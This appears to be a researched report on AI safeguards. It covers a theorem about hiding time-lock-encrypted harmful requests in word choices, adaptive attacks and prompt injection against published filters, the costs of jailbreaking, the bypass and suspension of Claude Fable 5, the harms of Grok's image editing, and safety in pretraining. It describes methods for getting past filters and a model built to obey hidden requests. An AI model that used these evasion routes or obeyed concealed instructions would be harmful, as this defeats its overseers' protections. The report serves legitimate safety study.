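Suppose p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so n = 33. Anyone else has to start with 2 and square ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time, which gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 2 × 10 = 20, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a large t, the maker's calculation is still quick, while the repeated squaring takes as long as the maker chooses.

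In the proof, an attacker uses the answer to a puzzle as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in a harmless-looking message by using them to choose between words that would fit equally well. The model recovers both from the word choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish these choices from ordinary variation in wording.

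The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved.
- The filter has much less computing time than the model.
- The filter has no access to the model's weights or internal calculations.
- The model decodes hidden messages of this kind and obeys them.

The last assumption is the most restrictive. Ball and colleagues build such a model for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They therefore prove that filters cannot protect every possible model, but not that filters must fail on Claude or ChatGPT. The danger is most realistic when a business puts its own filter around an untrusted supplier's model, because the supplier could have trained the model to respond to hidden messages. They also defend contrived examples in general. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million from users of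 the cryptocurrency network Ethereum through a flaw that experts had considered mainly theoretical.

Several kinds of filter remain possible under the theorem. A filter with as much computing power as the model could solve the puzzle, though Ball and colleagues ask why a company with a trustworthy system that powerful would not use it in place of the model. The theorem's assumption about internal access does not hold for a probe. A probe is far simpler than the model, but it uses the model's processing of the request, so it does not have to decode a disguised request by itself. This may be why Anthropic's probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier that needs thousands of times more computation.

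Developers can also filter the model's answers. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem that covers even filters more powerful than the model, but it applies only when the harm in an answer is itself hard to detect, as in a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They accept that a filter on answers is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a nerve agent are closer to that case, although an attacker can still ask for the instructions in a disguised form.

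### Twelve defences under attack

Developers tested many published filters too gently, which is a more ordinary weakness than the one in the theorem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences for language models using adaptive attacks, which had already exposed many defences of image classifiers. For most of the twelve, the developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

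The twelve defenses included protective instructions, extra training, hidden tests for tampering and four filters. The researchers tested the filters against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for another person. Their automated attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of the filters and 71 percent of the time against the fourth. Adding more filters did not solve the problem. Many of the successful messages looked like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary mail.

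People were better attackers than programs. The researchers ran a competition in which more than 500 participants collectively succeeded on every task in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69 percent. Testing a filter only with automated attacks would therefore have made it look safer than it was.

These results do not apply directly to Constitutional Classifiers, which were not among the twelve defences tested. At least three of the four filters were small networks, much less capable than the language models Anthropic uses, and the automated attacker received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real service would normally keep secret. Nasr and colleagues also assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They still consider filters useful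 against unskilled or opportunistic attackers.

### Raising the price of an attack

A filter can succeed without being unbreakable if getting past it takes more time, money or skill than most attackers have. Manufacturers apply similar reasoning when they rate some safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled burglar with tools, since any safe can eventually be opened.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, compares the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model, using a weakness that was already public. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The jailbreaks worked on 98 percent of requests to the earlier model and 89 percent of requests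 to the later one. The institute links such progress to extra layers of protection, including Constitutional Classifiers, new safety training and faster repairs.

However, the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. One model took five hours to break for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

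Protection against hacking requests had also improved by 2026, at least at OpenAI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the company's newest chatbot. The Decoder identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not confirm how well the final version worked.

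Expert hours are an imperfect measure because only the first attacker has to put them in. If that person publishes the jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes until the company blocks it. Automation can also reduce the hours needed. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Attackers can also choose a weaker model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by automatically combining known techniques. Here, a jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. Covering every area tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that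 finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

That figure applies only to FAR.AI's own tools and a fairly unskilled attacker. Forkast reports that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked even on long hacking tasks. The two results are compatible, since experts can find attacks that a program combining known techniques will miss.

The institute accepts that strong safeguards on the leading models will not prevent all misuse, because building a model with any given ability gets cheaper every year. But it argues that safeguards can delay when a dangerous ability becomes widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare. That delay may be less than a year for abilities that open-weight models soon acquire, since the institute's 2025 report puts open-weight models only four to eight months behind the best closed models.

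## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one language model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strict safety classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that protect important software. Three days later the US government restricted access to both after learning that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

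### Why Anthropic released two versions

The model was unusually good at hacking. In one test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two releases, models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's protections removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 percent of 250 attempts. Opus 4.8, previously the strongest model Anthropic sold to the general public, succeeded in 8.8 percent. The UK's AI Security Institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack a small company's poorly defended network once it was inside.

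Security staff want the same hacking skills as attackers, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it. If Anthropic had managed to remove the hacking knowledge from the weights, security staff would have lost it too. Filters let the company sell one model to two kinds of customer. But Fable 5 still had all of Mythos 5's abilities, so anyone who got completely past its filters could use them.

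### What happened to a risky request

Fable 5's filter for hacking combined a probe with a separate classifier, as Anthropic's newest Constitutional Classifiers do. Anthropic trained the filter mostly on long tasks, which the model carries out in many steps by itself, because the company thought such tasks would make large-scale misuse possible. Other classifiers covered biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers.

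When the filter blocked Fable 5, Opus 4.8 usually answered instead, and the user received a notice of the change. This made a false positive less disruptive than a refusal, because a programmer with a harmless question still got an answer, though from a weaker model. An attacker who triggered the filter got no more than Opus 4.8 would have given any user.

Anthropic tested the filter on tasks that involved attacking the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The filter triggered in 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 exchanges, so the stronger model had often done some of the work by then. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 did.

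The classifiers were one of several safeguards. Anthropic also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and looked for patterns of misuse in past conversations. It kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could look for these patterns, a change that it admitted harmed its relations with customers.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four categories. The table shows how it wanted Fable 5's classifiers to treat each one in July 2026.

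| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test it, turning a flaw into a working attack | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
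| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, investigating a break-in | Allow |

A classifier cannot separate these categories perfectly. Suppose it scores every request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and most dangerous requests score above 70. If the company blocks everything above 70, it will miss a dangerous request whose wording lowers its score to 60. If it blocks everything above 40, it will catch that request but also block all the harmless ones that score between 40 and 70.

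In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls this extra band the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. The margin also limits what a minor jailbreak can achieve. Someone who finds a wording that lowers the score a little may get help with a borderline request, such as finding a simple flaw, but still cannot get help with ransomware.

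CSO, a magazine for security managers, reported Anthropic's figure that fewer than 5 percent of sessions switched to the older model. That figure includes sessions spent writing essays or spreadsheets. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that the filter rerouted his routine work on responding to break-ins and examining evidence. These tasks resemble ones on Anthropic's list of benign uses. The filter's safety margin therefore mainly disrupted the work of people who defend computers for a living, except the small group with access to Mythos 5.

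### What testers found before the release

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but it did not expect them to be unbreakable. It planned to update them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic ran a public competition to jailbreak Opus 4.8, protected by nearly the same safeguards. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single task, but no universal one. Unlike real attackers, however, they could not automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

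Anthropic's automated attacker could do both. It got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Anthropic had chosen tasks that even its older models could usually do, so the low figure reflects the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

Expert testers at the AI Security Institute did better than the competitors. Within a few hours, they had a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. They were still working on this when the model went on sale. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because its testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks during a short test.

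Anthropic therefore knew at launch that skilled people could get some forbidden answers. It released the model because nobody had gotten broad, reliable help with attacks.

### From release to suspension and back

Almost immediately, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak, saying they had "liberated" Fable 5 and posting screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic disputed this, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information available elsewhere. It also argued that Pliny had talked the model out of refusing but had not defeated the separate classifiers, which provide the main protection against serious harm. Getting past a refusal is normally considered a jailbreak too,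 so the dispute was partly about which safeguards counted.

*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports a wider check by 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks from researchers. Of the techniques it already knew, 130 had worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the tests of Fable 5 short, so 11 is a minimum. The count shows a large improvement, but it does not measure how much harm each technique could do.

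The report that led to the suspension came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in protecting software. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, something its classifiers normally blocked as a precaution. According to Anthropic, the researchers essentially asked the model to read a particular program and fix what was wrong with it. Programmers routinely ask for the same thing, and the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a classifier would have trouble separating ordinary requests to fix code from attempts to find flaws.

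On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order used export controls, which keep sensitive technology from other countries, but it also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

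Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, and it trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

The new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic had already studied this technique, so the figure does not measure how well the classifier stops new ones. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging. This was hard to avoid because the technique closely resembled ordinary code repair.

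### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic considered the bypass minor because an attacker would have gained nothing by using Fable 5 instead of other models. Three less capable models (Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

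In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It said every company's safeguards have such weaknesses, so applying this standard to all companies would stop almost every new release. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence. It said the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

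The government did not explain its reasoning in the letter. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written by a security specialist, says the concern is that if people can get a leading model to produce hacking tools, those tools could reach someone who threatens national security. On this view, the abilities behind the filter matter more than what the first people to bypass it obtained. Even if they obtained something harmless, someone still has to find out whether the same method unlocks more dangerous abilities.

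Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not fully answer this concern. It shows that the tasks in the report were easy, but a technique that works on easy tasks might also work on hard ones. Anthropic said that the technique exposed none of the model's unusual abilities and reached only into the safety margin. This claim is more relevant, but its reliability depends on how thoroughly the company tried the technique on harder targets. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to see the bypass as minor. In its 12 June statement, it mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known flaws, and it did not mention the code for exploiting one of them until its later account.

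Anthropic's view has some outside support. The company reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government then lifted its controls within three weeks. Officials may have decided that the original danger was small, or that the new classifier had dealt with it.

Even if the bypass was serious, the order was a poor match for it. An American criminal could use the technique as easily as a foreign one. The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who did not need the bypass because Anthropic had deliberately given them a version with fewer safeguards.

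### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In early July the company published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models.
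- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack the technique works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. The assessor can then raise the level but not lower it. For example, a narrow, unreliable jailbreak might deserve a higher level if it has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software.

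Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two examples of how Anthropic rates jailbreaks. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces only a simple database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free software component that many companies' servers used to keep records of events. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own programs on those servers.

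Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell, when no other tool could. The jailbreak would have scored highly on capability gain. Using the same jailbreak to find the same flaw today would score zero, because the flaw is famous and every security scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

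The scale would favour Anthropic's reading of the Amazon report. If weaker models could do everything in the report, the jailbreak added no capability and would be rated CJS-0. The technique's potential to work on harder tasks would affect the rating only if someone demonstrated it, or if the assessor used the power to raise the level.

Measuring a jailbreak against other tools also means that scores can be low even when the total danger has grown. If several companies release equally dangerous models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them gives attackers little that they could not get from the others. The scale is much better for judging how urgently a company should repair a particular weakness than for judging whether anyone should have released such models.

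*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises two further problems. First, people may not trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates, just as they would not fully trust software makers to grade their own flaws. The paper's author would prefer an independent body to run the scale and suggests OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, though he helped found OWASP's rival scoring project. Second, the four axes leave out what the model is connected to, such as a company's live systems.

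### The safeguards that users could not see

Anthropic had reversed one safeguard before the suspension. It had worried that Fable 5 would help other companies build powerful AI faster, perhaps without adequate protection, so it had added a safeguard for requests about developing leading language models. Unlike the others, this safeguard was invisible. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for instance by changing the prompt or the model's internal numbers.

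The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the original description in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic expected the control to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Within 48 hours of the release, Anthropic dropped the secrecy and began openly sending flagged requests to an Opus model, as it already did with requests about hacking.

An invisible filter keeps attackers from learning from their failures, because they do not know that they have triggered it. But it also makes false positives much worse. A researcher whose harmless request triggered the filter would get a poor answer and might blame their own idea. Customers could not report the mistake either, so Anthropic would lose one of its main ways of finding the filter's errors.

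### Fewer blocks in later versions

Anthropic reduced the number of blocks with Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60 percent fewer per session on computer security.

Part of the improvement came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which computers run. This distinction is sensible because defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. However, many attackers can get source code too, because the code for much important software is public.

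Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that blocked requests fell again in November. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including drops of about 60 percent for computer security and 40 percent for biology. If both reductions for computer security applied to the same user, 100 blocks with Fable 5 would have become 40 with Fable 5.1 and 16 with Fable 5.2.

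Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, much of the original safety margin compensated for classifiers that could not yet distinguish defence from attack, and Anthropic could shrink the margin as the classifiers improved. Fewer blocks alone cannot show that the safeguards are equally robust, because a filter that misses more attacks also blocks less.

The evidence for Fable 5.1 is better. Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against it as against Fable 5. In Franco's study, which covered many kinds of harmful request besides hacking, persuasion worked much more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. Both results can be right because refusal training has to handle many harmful requests that Anthropic's specialised classifiers do not cover.

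### The search for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when it announced the model's return on 30 June. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for either model. A critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to use against a very capable model. A universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to find might not qualify, so the September statement rules out less than the June one.

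Trajectory Labs, an outside company that tests AI safeguards, searched for universal jailbreaks in Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, sending more than 6,500 requests, and found none. It also could not get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, it produced one by combining harmless-looking work from Fable 5.1 with help from a weaker model that had looser safeguards. Fable 5.1's classifiers had no access to the other model's activity. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as much alone, which would make the combination less worrying.

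The AI Security Institute, which had made the most progress against Fable 5, did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its 2025 report, so it is less reassuring that no universal jailbreak was found in the newer model when the institute could not test it before release.

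## Restrictions added to Grok's image editing after public harm

At first, people could get sexualised pictures of strangers from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, just by asking, whereas the experts who got past Fable 5's filters needed hours or days. xAI also owned the social network X, where Grok has a public account that answers users' posts. The company began restricting Grok's image editing in January 2026, after the account had posted millions of such pictures. For months, the restrictions covered some versions of Grok better than others.

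### What the tool allowed

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav. The Edge Singapore reported that it was free at first, with a daily limit. A user could tag Grok's account, point it to a photo from someone else's profile and briefly describe a change. Grok then posted the result publicly, whether or not the person in the photo had agreed.

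Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The feature was too new for anyone to say how much of the rise was due to Musk's post. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses. Some of the women were musicians or actresses, and others seemed to be ordinary X users. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery, found criminal pictures of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported.

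### How many pictures there were

Two groups estimated the scale independently: Conger and colleagues at the New York Times, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
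| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center also used AI to help sort its sample of 20,000 images. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and applied that share to everything Grok had posted.

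Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. The Center included men and children, and it counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess whether people had consented. Some of the three million images may therefore show people who altered their own photos for fun. Both estimates leave out everything users made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

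The figure for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Scaled up, they give an estimate of about 23,000 images over eleven days, but chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Judging a person's age in a generated picture adds further error. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

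### Three restrictions in January

The first restriction came on 8 January, when X told people who asked Grok's account for an image that they now had to be paying subscribers. X holds subscribers' names and card details, which might deter some of them from making illegal pictures. The number of images fell considerably.

The restriction to subscribers applied only to the Grok account's public replies. Mashable reported in *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns* that The Verge had found Grok's editing tools elsewhere on X still open to every user. TechSpot reported that people could use the separate Grok app without paying. Subscribers could still make the same pictures as before. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that victims and lawmakers called the change "insulting" and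 "not effective".

On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. The block worked fairly well against the most direct requests. Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly stopped putting women in bikinis, though it still produced some pictures of them in other close-fitting clothes. TechSpot mentioned reports that the block was easy to bypass. The block also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. The app reportedly still undressed real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

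The other January restriction switched the feature off in countries where such images are illegal. This block depends on how the company interprets each country's law. In Britain, for example, sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already a crime, but creating or requesting one became a crime only on 6 February. The block also cannot stop someone abroad from making an image of a British woman and posting it where people in Britain will see it. LexisNexis reported that several governments banned Grok altogether without waiting for the company to act.

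All these controls restricted particular ways for customers to reach the image model. The model could still make the pictures for anyone who reached it another way. The restrictions did help the victims in one respect, because Grok's account published fewer of the pictures under their posts. But they also moved the activity out of public view, where researchers could no longer count it, so nobody outside the company can say how far the total fell.

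In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of one American elected official were still available on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reports that the pictures and videos disappeared after journalists asked about them. X also removed links to such material. X and xAI, Grok's developer, had banned it for months, so the difficulty, at least on Grok.com, was finding it and enforcing the ban.

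### How the company explained it

X at first treated the problem as user misconduct. In early January it warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). When it announced the block on edits, it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. In April, after NBC reported that people were still creating sexual deepfakes, X replied that it strictly prohibited users from undressing real people with its tools.

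SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI early in 2026 and filed in May to sell shares to the public. *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026) reports that the filing described Grok's adult modes as "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings" and listed non-consensual imagery among the risks. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reports that the company had set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court. The company had a commercial reason to keep those modes, since two recent xAI employees quoted by Gruber (2026) estimated that sexual material made up well over half of Grok's traffic.

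### Britain: a law that covers X but not the app

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The Online Safety Act requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block a site.

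The Act was written for services where users see one another's posts, for search engines and for pornography sites. A chatbot that makes a picture for one person, without searching the internet, mostly falls outside it. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Like the company's first restrictions, the law covered the pictures on X but largely left out the app that could make them privately. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation into both X and xAI on the same day. It is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully and had suitable safeguards against harmful images.

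Ofcom also tested X and Grok directly. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom's researchers planned to audit them in February and March, using accounts and devices under Ofcom's control. By 14 October, nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had issued no provisional finding against X. Ofcom explains in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) that it had narrowed the case to illegal content to finish sooner. Meanwhile, it had found a flaw not directly related to the reports about Grok, which let some accounts reach pornography on X without an age check. X fixed this immediately.

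### The European Union: assessing the risk before release

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission says it will examine whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features, and submitted a report, before deploying them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

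X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item", according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered the chatbot because it was either part of X or closely related to it. The European Commission had not decided the case when that article appeared on 3 December. It has separately fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, and the US government is joining Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

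The EU has also changed its AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems made to produce non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material. The ban extends to general systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of annual turnover (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). A company in X's position would now need safeguards in place on the day of release, whether or not users share the pictures, because the duty applies to the AI system. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had enforced its existing ones.

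### The United States and elsewhere

In the United States, the dispute has gone largely to the courts. Ashley St. Clair, one of the women depicted, sued in January and said that the more she spoke out, the more such pictures people made of her. xAI countersued almost immediately, Fortune (2026) reported. Four other people have filed a proposed class action in San José, which xAI wants to move to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Governments in the United States, India and Malaysia also began inquiries in January.

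Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored* that American and British rules now require the removal of such images within 48 hours, while the EU has set no fixed deadline. At the average rate the Center estimated for those eleven days, Grok would have posted almost 550,000 more sexualised images before a 48-hour deadline passed.

### What was hard and what the company left open

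Parts of this problem are difficult for any developer. A photograph does not show whether the person in it agrees to the edit, and a model cannot always distinguish a woman of 19 from a girl of 17. A swimwear shop and a vindictive former partner may request nearly the same image. Any rule separating revealing from ordinary clothing will also leave borderline cases.

But a developer can avoid most of the question of consent by refusing to undress anyone who looks real, although this will also block some legitimate requests, such as a swimwear shop's. X announced roughly that rule 16 days after it launched the feature, which suggests that it could have had at least a crude version ready at launch. Requiring a subscription is even easier. There is also no obvious technical reason why a block that ran on X could not have run on the company's own app and website.

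Other decisions involved no technical difficulty. The company let people edit strangers' photographs, published the results automatically and offered modes with deliberately looser limits. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, and concludes that its guardrails "were removed, or never built". This is an opinion on which courts and regulators have yet to rule, but the dates and the uneven coverage support it.

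An earlier block would also have let some requests through, but it would probably have prevented a large share of the harm, because most people in the January surge seem to have been making simple requests on a free and very public tool. Persistent users are harder to stop. In June 2026, OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT's image generation after a BBC report, and researchers then found other ways around them.

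## Putting safety into pretraining instead

xAI restricted Grok's image editing only after people had used it to harm others. A developer of a language model can act much earlier, while the model is still learning to predict text. Researchers became interested in this because fine-tuning so easily removes safeguards that developers add in post-training. One explanation is that these safeguards simply come too late. By then the model has learned the harmful behaviour, and later training covers it up without replacing it. If so, the same safety training would last longer if the model received it earlier.

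A fair test of whether timing matters would give two models the same set of safety examples at different stages of training. Few experiments do this. Pretraining uses far more text than post-training, so a developer who moves safety into pretraining usually also gives the model much more safety material, and often a different kind.

### Three ways to change the training text

The most direct method is to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data. A program searches each document for suspicious terms, and a small classifier can then select which flagged documents to delete.

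Developers can also keep harmful text but rewrite it with context and warnings, or label it so that the model learns to distinguish it from other text. The third method is to add text about AI systems that behave well. A model acting as an AI assistant may draw on the text about AI it was trained on, and much of that text is science fiction about machines that turn against people.

### Labels from the first day

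*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of safety training during pretraining and after it, using models with only 124 million weights. An automatic scorer rated each sentence of the training text, for example for offensiveness, and a program put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still learned from all the text. The researchers then prompted the finished model with the "good" marker. The average estimated chance that its writing was offensive fell from 1.4 to 0.1 percent, with little loss of ability. Deleting the worst documents also worked well, but it reduced ability more on two of the three tasks.

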